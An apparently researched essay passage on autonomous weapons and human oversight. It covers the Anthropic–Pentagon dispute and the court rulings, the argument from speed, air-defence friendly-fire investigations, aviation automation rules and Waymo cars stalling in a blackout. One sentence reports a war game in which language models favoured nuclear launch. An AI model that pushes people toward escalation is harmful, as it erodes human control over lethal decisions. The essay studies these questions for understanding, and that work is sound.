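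Anthropic's Amodei argued that current AI was too unreliable to control weapons without endangering troops and civilians, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. A supplier may know more than a general about how its model fails, but none of these accounts mentions a test of Claude on any missile-defence task, so they don't show how reliable it would have been.

### The break and the court rulings

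On 24 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth demanded that Anthropic accept a term allowing all lawful uses within three days. Anthropic refused. Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude, and in early March Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk, which barred its products from military systems. Michael said that Google, OpenAI and xAI had agreed to the Pentagon's terms.

The designation drew partly on an earlier incident. After US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January, an Anthropic executive asked the contractor Palantir how the forces had used Claude. Michael told Pirate Wires that Anthropic had implied it might withdraw the software or add a restriction that stopped an operation. Anthropic denied raising such concerns and, in court, suggested there had been a misunderstanding.

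Hegseth had made the designations under two laws, and Anthropic challenged each in a separate court. On 27 August, a federal judge in San Francisco struck down one designation. CBS News' *Judge rules Trump administration illegally punished AI firm Anthropic* reported that she found the government had punished the company for protected speech. On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one.

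Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the appeals ruling, which concerns a law covering the risk that somebody will manipulate a product so that it stops working when needed. Anthropic said it had no remote "kill switch". The majority replied that the company shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and that its good intentions made no difference. The majority also found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its views on AI. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the law covers deliberate subversion, not a contractor who openly enforces limits that the government dislikes.

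On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not ruled on the request by 20 November, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that it would probably grant it.

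The rulings concern what the government may do to a company that restricts its product, and they leave open whether a machine should be allowed to fire by itself. Under the designation that survived, a supplier that insists on limits risks losing the military's business. This leaves more of that question for the Pentagon to decide, under whatever its own directive requires.

### The argument from speed

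Michael's 90-second scenario is an example of a general argument for letting machines use force without approval:

1. The decision window is shorter than the time a person needs to decide.
2. The machine can tell targets from everything else well enough.
3. A wrong shot costs less than a missed one.
4. No decision that a person could make earlier would be enough.

If all four premises are true, a machine has to make the decision itself. The premises can be true of one use of force and false of another, so a good case for automatic missile defence does not necessarily support other automatic weapons.

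### Intercepting a missile

A missile flying at five times the speed of sound covers about 150 kilometres in 90 seconds. An intercontinental missile takes around half an hour to reach its target, which can leave crews several minutes to decide. They have much less time if the plan is to hit the missile soon after launch, while its engines are still burning. Michael tied his 90 seconds to Golden Dome, a planned US shield that would put some of its interceptors in orbit. The short window therefore results partly from the design, and planners who choose it should expect to automate more of the decision.

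If detecting the missile takes 30 of the 90 seconds and the interceptor needs 45 to reach it, a person has 15 seconds to act. That may be enough to stop an obviously wrong launch, but not to investigate a doubtful one. The first premise then holds for careful approval but not for a simple veto. In a large barrage, a person may not have time even to veto each shot.

The second premise is easier to satisfy in missile defence than almost anywhere else, because few civilian objects fall towards a city at several kilometres a second. Michael argued that a human operator might not be able to identify the target by eye, and that AI could help tell warheads from decoys. Identification is harder shortly after launch, because a rocket carrying a satellite can look much like one carrying a warhead.

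Michael called interception in space low risk because the weapon is aimed only at "something that's trying to get you". This supports the third premise as long as interceptors are plentiful. Suppose an attack has 4 warheads and 16 decoys, and the defence has 10 interceptors. If the software flags 95% of warheads and 20% of decoys, it flags seven objects on average, and the defence can fire at all of them. With 50 decoys, it flags nearly 14. If the defence can't rank them, it will waste interceptors on decoys, and on average more than one of the four warheads will face no interceptor. Shooting down another country's satellite launch by mistake would do far more harm than wasting an interceptor.

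The fourth premise fails. A government can decide in peacetime that it wants to stop any warhead falling on its cities, and nothing it learns in the last 90 seconds is likely to change its mind. The machine still has to identify the warhead, but people can decide in advance to use force.

Directive 3000.09 already reflects much of this reasoning, though not for every system Michael mentioned. He also asked who could object to a laser that shoots down drones over a base full of sleeping soldiers. That weapon fits the exemption well if an operator supervises it. A space-based shield for a whole country is harder to describe as "local defense" of a base or ship, so it would probably need the full senior review.

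### Striking a crewed target

A ship's crew may have less than a minute to respond to an aircraft diving at them. Most strikes on people allow more time to decide, because the attacker chooses the moment. A drone that finds a truck can usually follow it while somebody looks at the pictures. If the drone loses its radio link, nobody can approve the strike. The attacker may then miss an opportunity, whereas failing to stop a missile kills people on the defender's own side.

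Identification is also much harder. An aircraft may be hostile, friendly or civilian, and its transponder may be broken. Soldiers may be wounded or trying to surrender, in which case the law protects them from attack. Software has to recognise these conditions from sensor data that may not show them. Anthropic's reliability argument is strongest here, and even Michael said that the military was developing procedures to match the level of autonomy to the risk.

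The consequences of a false alarm also differ. In the earlier threshold example, a battery could fire at a 20% probability that the target was hostile if a false alarm would only waste an interceptor, but needed 91% if it would bring down a friendly aircraft. A detector good enough to defend a base against drones may fall far below the standard for firing at aircraft.

An earlier decision can sometimes be enough. For example, a navy might announce a closed zone around a ship, check that no civil flights cross it, and let the ship's guns fire automatically inside it for two hours. If an airliner then strays into the zone, the earlier decision no longer fits the facts. Even if this supports the fourth premise, it does not help the case for automatic fire, because the machine has no better basis for the decision if the commander could not know in advance who would be on board and the sensors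 can't determine it either.

### Retaliating

Retaliation rarely has to happen within 90 seconds. An interceptor that launches late is useless, but a country that strikes back an hour later can do almost as much damage to its attacker as one that strikes back immediately. A country has more need to strike back quickly if it expects the first attack to destroy its weapons or its leaders. Submarines reduce that need because they are hard to find and can fire days afterwards.

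The machine would also have to identify the attacker and determine whether the attack was real. In 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm, partly because he thought a real first strike would involve many more missiles. He was right; the system had misclassified reflected sunlight as missile launches. This is only one case, but Petrov used knowledge about how wars start that the warning system did not have.

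The third premise is false for nuclear retaliation. Suppose waiting an hour does 1 unit of harm and a mistaken strike does 1,000, which is probably far too low. The strike would be justified only if the probability of a real attack were above 99.9%. Retaliation also faces legal limits that interception usually does not. Article 51 bans reprisals against civilians, so an enemy's attack on a city does not permit a machine or a person to attack civilians in return.

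Each British prime minister writes sealed letters that tell submarine commanders what to do if an attack has destroyed the government. The letters delegate authority in advance, but a human crew has to establish that this has happened before opening the letter. A senior US defence official told the Washington Post that a human remains in the loop for every decision on nuclear use, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. Paul Dean of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit organisation, replied that AI might still influence that person, a concern he linked to a recent war game in which language models favoured launching.

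### Authority given in advance

Pre-delegated authority is the best reply to the argument from speed because it allows for the fact that people can be too slow but does not leave the choice to the machine. Armed forces have long relied on it through rules of engagement, which set out when soldiers may fire without asking. A sentry under attack, for example, does not have to contact headquarters first.

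An order for an automatic battery could be specific. A commander might permit it to fire until dawn at objects within 20 kilometres that are below a certain size and descending towards the base faster than any civil aircraft. The order would lapse if a friendly flight entered the area, and an operator could cancel it at any time. The commander would have exercised judgment about a known place and night, with hours to take advice. Because most of the checking happens before the battery is switched on, "feasible" precautions can increase even as the time to react to an incoming object shrinks.

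Such an order becomes less reliable with time. Suppose there is a 2% chance each hour that something makes it unsafe, such as a diverted airliner or an unannounced patrol. The probability that the order is still safe is about 89% after six hours and 62% after a full day. Short permissions that commanders have to renew are therefore better than open-ended ones. But renewal takes staff and attention, and a tired commander may start to renew the order without thinking.

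It also matters who gives the permission. A field commander can see the local situation and change an order overnight, but a supplier can't, which is a reason not to settle individual engagements by contract. However, a field commander may know little about how the software fails, so a supplier's warning or a senior review is useful. A sensible division would leave engineers and reviewers to determine what a weapon can do reliably, and commanders to decide when to use it within those limits.

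Plans for a new US command could affect this division. Hegseth announced the Autonomous Warfare Command in September 2026, and it is due to begin operating by October 2027, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). The memo covers matters such as staffing and buying equipment but does not move the authority to fire. The Senate committee's draft bill, however, would make a similar command responsible for doctrine. That command's officers might then write the standard conditions for automatic fire that local commanders now set or adapt.

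### Escalation between automated forces

The main objection to pre-delegation is that two permissions can each be sensible but produce a bad result together. Each commander decides only what their own weapons will do if the other side fires, so nobody decides how the two systems will interact.

Suppose two opposing navies have each authorised their ships to answer every incoming shot automatically within two seconds. If they return 1.5 shots on average for each one they receive, a single mistaken shot leads to a volley of about 58 shots after 20 seconds. After 30 seconds, when an admiral may only just have understood the first report, the volley is about 440 shots. If they return 0.8 shots on average, the exchange usually dies out. Whether a mistaken shot escalates therefore depends on both sides' settings, which each side keeps secret from the other.

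Financial markets have had a comparable problem. On 6 May 2010, automated trading helped push US share prices down by about 9% before they largely recovered, within roughly half an hour. Stock exchanges can halt trading when prices fall too fast, but no outside authority can halt a clash between two navies in the same way. An enemy or a third country might also trigger a clash on purpose. According to DefenseScoop, Senator Ruben Gallego warned Hegseth in a letter that hastily fielded systems increase the risk of foreign adversaries deliberately triggering incidents.

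The danger of escalation is much smaller for interception, because an interceptor destroys the incoming weapon without giving the other side's automated systems a new attack to respond to. The danger grows when the system may also strike the ship or launcher that fired, and it is greatest for retaliation. This difference in danger is a stronger reason than speed to treat the three uses differently, since a strike on a launcher may be just as urgent as an interception.

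Commanders could also cap the number of automatic shots. If each navy's ships had to stop after ten and wait for a person, the mistaken shot would lead to at most 20 more before somebody had to decide. In a real attack, however, the side that stops first may lose ships while it waits. Interceptors don't need the same cap, so a navy could keep shooting down missiles automatically while a person decides whether to fire back.

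## Accident investigations in air defence and aviation

An air-defence crew that may fire in self-defence has pre-delegated authority and relies on a machine's output to judge when that authority applies. Investigators have reconstructed several cases in which crews fired at aircraft that posed no threat. They established, in varying detail, what the display showed, how long people had to decide, which rule applied and who gave the order. Accidents in civil and military flying have also led authorities to decide in advance whether a person or a machine should prevail in the cockpit.

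### Two Patriot shootdowns in 2003

*Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) counts 11 engagements by US Patriot batteries during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Nine of the engagements destroyed ballistic missiles, and the other two destroyed allied aircraft, killing three aircrew. John Hawley, a psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, worked on Patriot for decades and studied both shootdowns for the Army.

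In the early hours of 23 March, a Royal Air Force Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait from a mission over Iraq. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) reports that as it began to descend, a Patriot crew's radar display marked the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, coming straight at them. An electronic "friend or foe" query got no reply. The crew had about a minute to decide. Self-defence rules let them fire at anything that met the criteria for such a missile, and the Tornado met them all. They fired, killing the pilot and navigator instantly.

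The Patriot crew had followed the rules. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command found no negligence and attributed the misidentification to the Tornado's failed transponder. The British inquiry treated the transponder as one of eight contributory factors, five of which concerned the battery. The criteria in Patriot's computer covered anti-radiation missiles from around the world, not just those Iraq might have, so they were broad enough to fit a descending jet. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had only a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and a poor picture of the airspace.

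Waiting would probably have saved the Tornado, because Patriot would have reclassified it as the aircraft's flight path changed. But the crew had trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and a crew that waits while a real anti-radiation missile approaches may be killed. Hawley puts the decision time at under 10 seconds rather than a minute, perhaps because the two figures start from different moments. The difference matters for judging the crew, since a minute might allow a call through the relay and 10 seconds would not.

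After this shootdown, commanders wanted another check before Patriot fired. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) explains that they left the system in automatic mode but had batteries put their launchers on standby, so nothing could fire until somebody made a launcher ready. On 2 April, radar interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile. *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* reports that two batteries told their command centre a missile was incoming. The tactical director there ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only that they should prepare. The batteries were still in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. There was no missile, and the interceptor's seeker found a US Navy F/A-18 instead. The pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, was killed.

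Nobody decided to fire in this case. Putting the launchers on standby had made Patriot hold fire by default, and an order that sounded like preparation made firing the default again. The director either did not know that the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot under pressure.

The same interference can affect neighbouring radars, so the reports from two batteries did not necessarily confirm each other, though they may have appeared to. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reported that operators at both batteries and the command centre had mistaken the jet for a missile. On Hawley's account, they were looking at a false track, with no real object behind it. This distinction affects the remedy, because better criteria for telling jets from missiles would not remove a false track.

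An Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director because it found there had been enough evidence to abort the engagement after launch. Hawley thought the reprimand was unwarranted and called the finding an obvious case of hindsight bias. Investigators who know that a track was false can easily pick out the signs that should have raised doubts, but the director had to do so while apparently under missile attack.

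### How an untrained crew makes a system automatic

Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s designed to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Safeguard's computer ran most of the battle after a person gave permission to start. That suited a nuclear war high above any air traffic, but Patriot works lower, where friendly aircraft fly and targets are harder to identify. In its early guidance, the Army told crews not to use the automatic mode.

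The guidance changed after the 1991 Gulf War, in which crews used the automatic mode against Iraqi Scud missiles. According to Hawley, the apparent success made the Army complacent. It used less experienced crews and trained them less, though supervising the machine had become harder. Hawley had described the risks in a 1992 working paper. After the shootdowns, one of the Army's lead investigators told him that he had predicted everything that happened.

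Hawley's main finding is that an automated system becomes fully automated in practice if its crew is inadequately trained. Suppose Patriot wrongly recommends firing at ten friendly aircraft. A crew that recognises nine of the errors will fire once, but one that approves every recommendation will fire ten times, as the automatic mode would, and its approval will only add delay.

US forces had long required "positive human control" over such weapons, but the requirement did little to prevent this. Hawley reports that officials considered it met if there was "a warm body" at the console. In *Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems*, Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2006) propose a stricter meaning, under which a decision to fire counts as human control only if it results from conscious problem solving. This is a better test of human judgment than who pressed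 the button, but it is harder to check, because inspectors need difficult exercises, including some in which the machine is wrong, to find out whether an operator is thinking and not just present.

Training alone may not be enough. In 2004, Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air-defence school, asked Hawley's laboratory how to keep crews alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley doubts that anyone can do this reliably, because people are poor at watching a machine that is nearly always right. He also criticises the automatic mode, which was mostly all or nothing and gave operators few chances to influence an engagement once it had started.

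This explanation fits both shootdowns, and it is more than hindsight because the warning was written 11 years earlier. But two cases cannot show how much better an expert crew would have done, and they give a poor estimate of Patriot's error rate. Two friendly aircraft in 11 engagements is 18%, but with so few engagements the long-run rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 52%. As a share of all the aircraft Patriot tracked, the rate was tiny. The Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel, noted that coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in an area with some 60 Patriot units. Patriot therefore had millions of chances to misjudge a friendly aircraft, so even a very rare fault could bring one down.

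### Changes to Patriot

The Air Force's immediate response to the F/A-18 shootdown was to bar Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. This protected aircraft, but ballistic missiles often arrive too fast for a unit to request permission. Hawley writes that the order in effect took Patriot out of the fight. Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles, so the policy was never really tested.

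*Not by widgets alone* (2011), Hawley's article in Armed Forces Journal, describes a later equipment setting called Weapon Safe, which requires operators to consent explicitly before the system engages a track. Like launcher standby, it prevents automatic firing, but an order to ready the launchers no longer amounts to an order to shoot. The Army also tested a larger command post for each battalion, in response to the view that two people in a van could no longer run the battle alone. The post was similar in concept to the combat information centre on a Navy cruiser.

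Training changed less. Crews now practise situations like those of 2003 and learn to question the system's classifications. But when the Army tested new Patriot software in 2006, Hawley's team still saw "all-too-frequent" simulated friendly-fire incidents, and in 2017 he reported that they still occurred in tests, especially when events did not follow the script. The Army had not substantially lengthened its training, and it kept moving soldiers to other jobs before they became expert. Equipment that requires an operator's consent brings a person back into the decision, but the operator must still know enough to judge when to refuse.

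### Aegis and the USS Vincennes

The US Navy's Aegis system does much the same job at sea as the Army's Patriot and has similar modes, but Kahn and colleagues find that the two services used their systems very differently. Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement Patriot's default mode. On an Aegis ship, several qualified sailors work on identifying each track, even when the system could do it alone. Crews can switch on automatic functions separately, for example letting Aegis identify tracks in one area without letting it fire.

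Navy training also encourages sailors to doubt their equipment. Kahn and colleagues quote a 1991 manual that warned that the identification system might be faulty when a contact did not reply, and told crews to get as many aircraft as possible to check. But if there was no time for that, crews were to assume that the contact was an enemy, the same assumption that led to the deaths of the Tornado's crew.

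The worst Aegis accident happened on 3 July 1988, when the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed all 290 people on board. The Airbus had taken off from Bandar Abbas, an Iranian airport that military aircraft also used, while the Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats. Aegis recorded that the aircraft was climbing and sending a civilian transponder code, but crew members told the captain, Will Rogers, that it was an Iranian F-14 fighter descending towards the ship.

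The Navy's inquiry found that Rogers had about three minutes and 40 seconds between first hearing of a possible threat and deciding to fire. During that time the ship was still manoeuvring and shooting at the gunboats. Radio warnings to the aircraft got no answer. Rogers had the authority to fire in self-defence and used it when the aircraft was about 10 miles away.

The crew had reasons to expect an attack. Kahn and colleagues mention intelligence warnings about that weekend, and an Iraqi jet had hit another American ship, the USS Stark, the year before. The inquiry concluded that stress and expectation had led the crew to distort the data without realising it. Because the crew wrongly believed the contact was an F-14, a report that it was diving then seemed plausible.

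The data were largely correct, but the equipment made them hard to use. Aegis's large screens did not show altitude, so sailors had to read it from a small display and compare successive numbers to see whether the aircraft was climbing. The report of a military transponder code may have come from a fighter on the ground at Bandar Abbas, because an operator had left the query set to the airport's location instead of moving it with the airliner. Both problems would have been minor in a quiet exercise, but during a gun battle, with a four-minute deadline, they seemed to give some support to the crew's mistaken belief.

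The Vincennes case is therefore almost the reverse of the Tornado case. The Patriot crew accepted their machine's wrong classification, while the Vincennes crew received correct information from theirs but acted on something else. Requiring more human judgment would have helped the Tornado, but the Vincennes already had a full crew making judgments.

### The USS Gettysburg

In December 2024, the Aegis cruiser USS Gettysburg was protecting the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. Houthi forces in Yemen had been firing drones and missiles at Navy ships for over a year. A year later, the Navy published its investigation of what followed, and Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) describes much of the sequence of events.

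On the evening of 21 December, the carrier launched strikes on Yemen. Link 16, the data network that lets ships and jets share their positions, was down for about three hours. The Houthis hit back sooner than expected, and commanders reassigned some of the returning jets to defend the ships. The change surprised the Gettysburg's captain, Justin Hodges, who called superiors to voice concern. Later, people on the ship believed that all friendly aircraft had landed, when several were still in the air. The ship had tagged two of them as "unknown".

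At about 11:25 p.m. Greenwich time, the Gettysburg mistook an F/A-18 approaching the carrier to land for an anti-ship cruise missile and fired at it. The two crew members saw the interceptor turn towards them and ejected before it hit. About a minute later, the ship fired at a second F/A-18, and the missile passed one or two plane lengths behind the jet. The ship also targeted a third F/A-18 but did not fire. Someone called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us". The strike group's battle watch captain gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes.

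The investigation found serious equipment faults. According to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, the ship's identification system had failed repeatedly, and the sailors on watch did not know it was failing that night. The ship had restricted its main radar while a helicopter landed, and the radar plane overhead was also having trouble. The Navy then discovered that the identification fault affected Aegis ships generally. It has spent more than $55 million on fixing the system since the shootdown.

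Investigators nevertheless held Hodges responsible. They judged that the decision to shoot was wrong given the information available, but noted that the captain had lost situational awareness and that the team could not help him regain it. In a statement quoted by Janes, the Navy blamed a lack of joint training, a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser, and a lack of cohesion in the strike group. The Gettysburg had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the group and had taken no part in planning that night's mission.

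These findings show that people relied on equipment that was not working. They are weaker evidence about automation than the Patriot shootdowns, because they do not show that the decision to fire was automated or that Hodges deferred to a recommendation from Aegis. The case does show that putting a person in charge of the decision offers little protection if that person's information comes from the faulty machine. A missing reply is uninformative when the identification system is down, but a sailor who thought the system was working would have taken it as evidence of an enemy.

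### Friendly fire in 2026

On 2 March 2026, during the war with Iran, three American F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait, and all six crew members ejected safely. U.S. Central Command's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) said Kuwaiti air defences had shot them down by mistake. AVweb's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Suspected in Downing of Three U.S. F-15Es* then reported that a Kuwaiti fighter pilot responding to Iranian drones might have fired the missiles. Central Command had not confirmed this, but if it is true, a pilot chose the targets, not an automated battery.

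On 4 December, an American F-16 crashed near the Strait of Hormuz after its pilot ejected. Toropin (2026) reported in *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East* that another American aircraft had fired on it and that the investigation was still open two days later. Neither case has produced a finding that automation played a role. Both happened during drone and missile attacks. Such attacks can put friendly jets and enemy weapons in the same airspace and leave little time to tell them apart, a problem similar to the one the Gettysburg's crew faced.

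Toropin also reports that the Pentagon will now say "Incorrect Targeting" instead of "friendly fire". The change makes such cases slightly harder to count, because researchers will have to search for both terms. The new term also covers very different errors, from a false radar track to a pilot's visual mistake.

### Redactions and uncounted successes

Military investigators can examine recordings and question crews that outsiders cannot reach, but they publish only part of what they learn. The Army boards' reports on the Patriot shootdowns are classified, and the public knows some of their sharpest criticisms only because Hawley quoted them. The Navy redacted names, penalties and many of the conclusions from the Gettysburg report. Some of this secrecy is justified, since an enemy who knew exactly how Patriot classifies missiles could design a missile to look like an airliner. But the secrecy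 also prevents independent engineers from checking whether the repairs address the cause.

Investigators also do not usually count the occasions when a crew correctly refused to fire. Suppose that during a war, a system wrongly recommends firing at 52 friendly aircraft, and crews reject 50 of the recommendations. Investigators will study the two shootdowns, which human approval failed to prevent. Anyone who reads only their reports could conclude that approval is worthless, although it prevented 96% of the errors. Armed forces could estimate the share of wrong recommendations that crews reject by keeping records of rejected recommendations, or by inserting false tracks into exercises and counting how many shots crews refuse. Laboratory experiments on automation bias use a similar method.

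### Überlingen and the rule for collision warnings

Civil aviation investigators publish far more than air defence investigators do, because international rules require them to try to prevent accidents rather than assign blame. One of their reports led to a clear rule for conflicts between a person and a machine.

Airliners carry a traffic collision avoidance system, TCAS, which queries the transponders of nearby aircraft. If two aircraft are on a collision course, their units coordinate to direct one crew to climb and the other to descend. TCAS works independently of air traffic control, and in 2002 a controller normally learned of its advice only if a pilot reported it.

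On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev carrying mostly schoolchildren and a Boeing 757 cargo plane were both flying at 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany. A single controller in Zurich was covering two workstations while a colleague rested. Technicians had taken the main telephone line and part of the conflict-warning system out of service for maintenance. Controllers in Karlsruhe saw the danger but could not get through to Zurich. The German investigators' report describes the last 50 seconds before the collision.

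| Seconds before the collision | What happened |
|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS warned both crews of nearby traffic |
| 43 | The controller told the Tupolev to descend |
| 36 | TCAS told the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend |
| 29 | The controller, unaware of this advice, repeated the order to descend |
| 22 | TCAS told the Boeing to descend faster |
| 8 | TCAS told the Tupolev to climb faster |
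| 0 | The aircraft collided, killing all 71 people on board |

The Boeing's pilots followed their TCAS instruction to descend. The Tupolev's co-pilot pointed out that the TCAS instruction was to climb, but the crew kept following the controller's instruction to descend, and the two aircraft collided.

The investigators found that the Tupolev's crew should have followed TCAS, and that the instructions available to pilots were incomplete and partly contradictory. The Tupolev's operating manual described TCAS as an additional aid and stressed obedience to air traffic control, while other guidance prohibited manoeuvring against TCAS advice. The investigators also blamed the air traffic control company for tolerating a single controller on duty at night.

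The collision would probably have been avoided if both crews had given priority to the same source, whether TCAS or the controller. The Tupolev would have climbed if both had put TCAS first, and the Boeing would have stayed level if both had put the controller first, because the controller had not told it to descend. Each crew's choice was reasonable by itself, but the combination was dangerous. A similar mismatch had nearly caused two Japan Airlines jets to collide in 2001, but the resulting call for a clear international rule came too late to prevent the Überlingen collision.

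In 2003, the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN body for civil aviation, made clear that pilots must follow TCAS advice even if it contradicts the controller, and that the controller must not try to change an aircraft's path while its pilots are doing so. This makes sense because TCAS updates its calculation about once a second and coordinates both aircraft, while a controller's radar picture may be several seconds old. Some warnings take priority over TCAS, such as a warning that the aircraft is about to stall or hit the ground.

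The pilots still fly the aircraft, but the rule removes most of their discretion. They no longer have to decide within half a minute which of two instructions is based on better information. Airbus has gone further on some airliners by letting the autopilot fly the manoeuvre.

### The F-16's automatic pull-up

Fighter pilots sometimes fly into the ground because they are disoriented, absorbed in a target or unconscious after a hard turn. Such crashes had caused about three-quarters of F-16 pilot deaths before the US Air Force began fitting the jets with an automatic ground collision avoidance system in 2014. The system can take control from the pilot.

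The system continuously predicts the jet's path and compares it with a digital terrain map. It also calculates the path the jet would take if it began to pull up now. When that escape path is about to touch the ground, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up at five times the force of gravity. It returns control as soon as the jet is clear, and the pilot can override it at any point.

Its developers gave first priority to doing no harm, second to not interfering with the pilot's mission, and third to preventing a collision. This came last because pilots would switch off a system that kept seizing the controls during low flying, and it could not prevent collisions once it was off.

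The second requirement explains why the system waits so long. A jet diving at 45 degrees and 250 metres per second loses about 450 metres while pulling up at five times the force of gravity, plus perhaps 250 metres while it rolls level and the pull builds. Starting two seconds earlier than necessary would raise the height at which the system intervenes by about 350 metres, and it would then often interrupt alert pilots who were about to pull up themselves. By waiting until almost the last moment, the system leaves the pilot nearly all the available time to decide, and acts only when a pilot who still meant to recover would already have done so.

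In 2016, a student pilot in Arizona lost consciousness during a hard turn, and his F-16 dived towards the ground. The instructor shouted over the radio for him to recover. The jet's automatic recovery system pulled it up, and the student woke and flew home. By the early 2020s, the Air Force credited the system with saving at least ten pilots. This record, a rare count of cases that went well, is easier to trust than most claims about prevented accidents because flight data show the dive, the pilot's lack of response and the automatic recovery.

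### Why a fixed order suits the cockpit

These two aviation systems have a much easier task than an air-defence battery.

| | TCAS | F-16 ground avoidance | Patriot in self-defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it must recognise | A transponder on a collision course | Ground on a stored map | A hostile missile or aircraft |
| What follows | A climb or descent | A pull-up | The launch of an interceptor |
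| Cost of a false alarm | A brief change of height | A few seconds of lost control | Possibly a friendly crew |

Neither aviation system has to judge whether anyone is hostile. An aircraft about to hit a mountain is in danger whatever its pilot intends, and so are two airliners on a collision course. Engineers can test the few possible manoeuvres thousands of times. The systems can also act on weaker evidence than an air defence battery can, because climbing needlessly does much less harm than firing needlessly.

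A fixed order stops working if false alarms become frequent or the manoeuvre itself is dangerous. Boeing's 737 MAX had software that pushed the nose down if the aircraft was climbing too steeply, a task as narrow as the F-16 system's. The software relied on a single sensor at a time. On two flights, in 2018 and 2019, false readings led it to push the nose down repeatedly, even after the pilots had corrected it, and they could not regain control. The crashes killed 346 people.

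Air defence could use a fixed order more safely for holding fire than for firing. For example, a ship's system might block any shot at a climbing aircraft with a civilian transponder code unless the captain deliberately removed the block. That would probably have saved Flight 655, or at least forced someone to check the altitude. But an enemy pilot could copy the code and climb towards the ship. The block would also not have protected the Tornado, whose transponder was silent, and would have done little for the jets near the Gettysburg, because the ship's system for receiving transponder replies was faulty.

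## Records of robotaxis at emergencies

A robotaxi that holds up an ambulance usually leaves no wreckage to study, so the evidence comes from dispatch logs, regulatory filings and what the companies choose to publish. These records are incomplete, but they cover real emergencies and hundreds of cars. They include an evening in San Francisco when a human check that Waymo had added for safety left its cars blocking the streets.

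### Early complaints in San Francisco

In the months before California approved commercial robotaxi service in August 2023, San Francisco's fire and transport chiefs reported dozens of cases of the cars stopping and holding up traffic, according to Fortune. The same year, a driverless car from Cruise, a General Motors company, collided with a fire engine, and one passenger went to hospital. By July 2026, fire officers had written 31 internal reports about driverless cars, Mariano Elias of the fire department told ABC7 San Francisco.

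Elias also described engines ending up nose to nose with a Waymo car that had detected the siren and stopped. California's rule requires a car to pull over as well as stop, so stopping in the engine's path does not satisfy it.

If a fire crew doesn't have room to drive around a robotaxi, a firefighter has to get out and deal with it. The filing *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) describes the usual steps. The firefighter tries hand signals, then speaks to the company through the car's outside microphone. If the remote staff can't move the car, they release the controls so that the firefighter can drive it away.

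### The blackout of 20 December 2025

On the Saturday before Christmas, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic signals went dark. Waymo designs its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day.

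Sometimes, however, a car sent a remote assistant a request to confirm that it should cross. The Voice of San Francisco reports that the cars handled the early part of the blackout with few problems, but requests increased towards evening until the staff could not keep up. Some cars stayed at the junctions while they waited for an answer.

Waymo told the state regulator in a filing that 829 of its cars spent some time in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. According to SFMTA, Waymo also disclosed that these cars made 1,593 stops of more than two minutes, an average of about two per car, and that in 96% of them the car drove on without anyone having to retrieve it. A summary by the county's transportation authority, SFCTA, mistakenly describes more than 1,500 stalled cars, which is more than Waymo had in the area.

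The other 4% is about 64 stops. SFCTA counts at least 63 cases in which someone had to retrieve a car manually. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) gives Waymo's count as 62 retrievals by its roadside staff or tow trucks and two by first responders, but the city's records show first responders moving cars in at least four incidents.

SFMTA's filing gives times for three emergencies that Waymo cars obstructed.

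| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2:20 p.m. | The first fire crew reached the burning substation and found a Waymo car blocking traffic. Firefighters had to move it to let other units in |
| 5:14 p.m. | An ambulance set out for a call near 7th Street. A disabled Waymo car stopped it on the way |
| 5:28 p.m. | City staff called Waymo's hotline to have that car moved |
| 5:32 p.m. | Firefighters set out for a second fire, near Grant Avenue, and the city sent robotaxi companies a message to avoid the area |
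| 5:43 p.m. | Dispatchers called the hotline because a Waymo car was blocking Grant Avenue completely |
| 5:53 p.m. | A dispatcher was still on hold about Grant Avenue |
| 5:55 p.m. | City staff called again about the ambulance. Waymo suspended its service |

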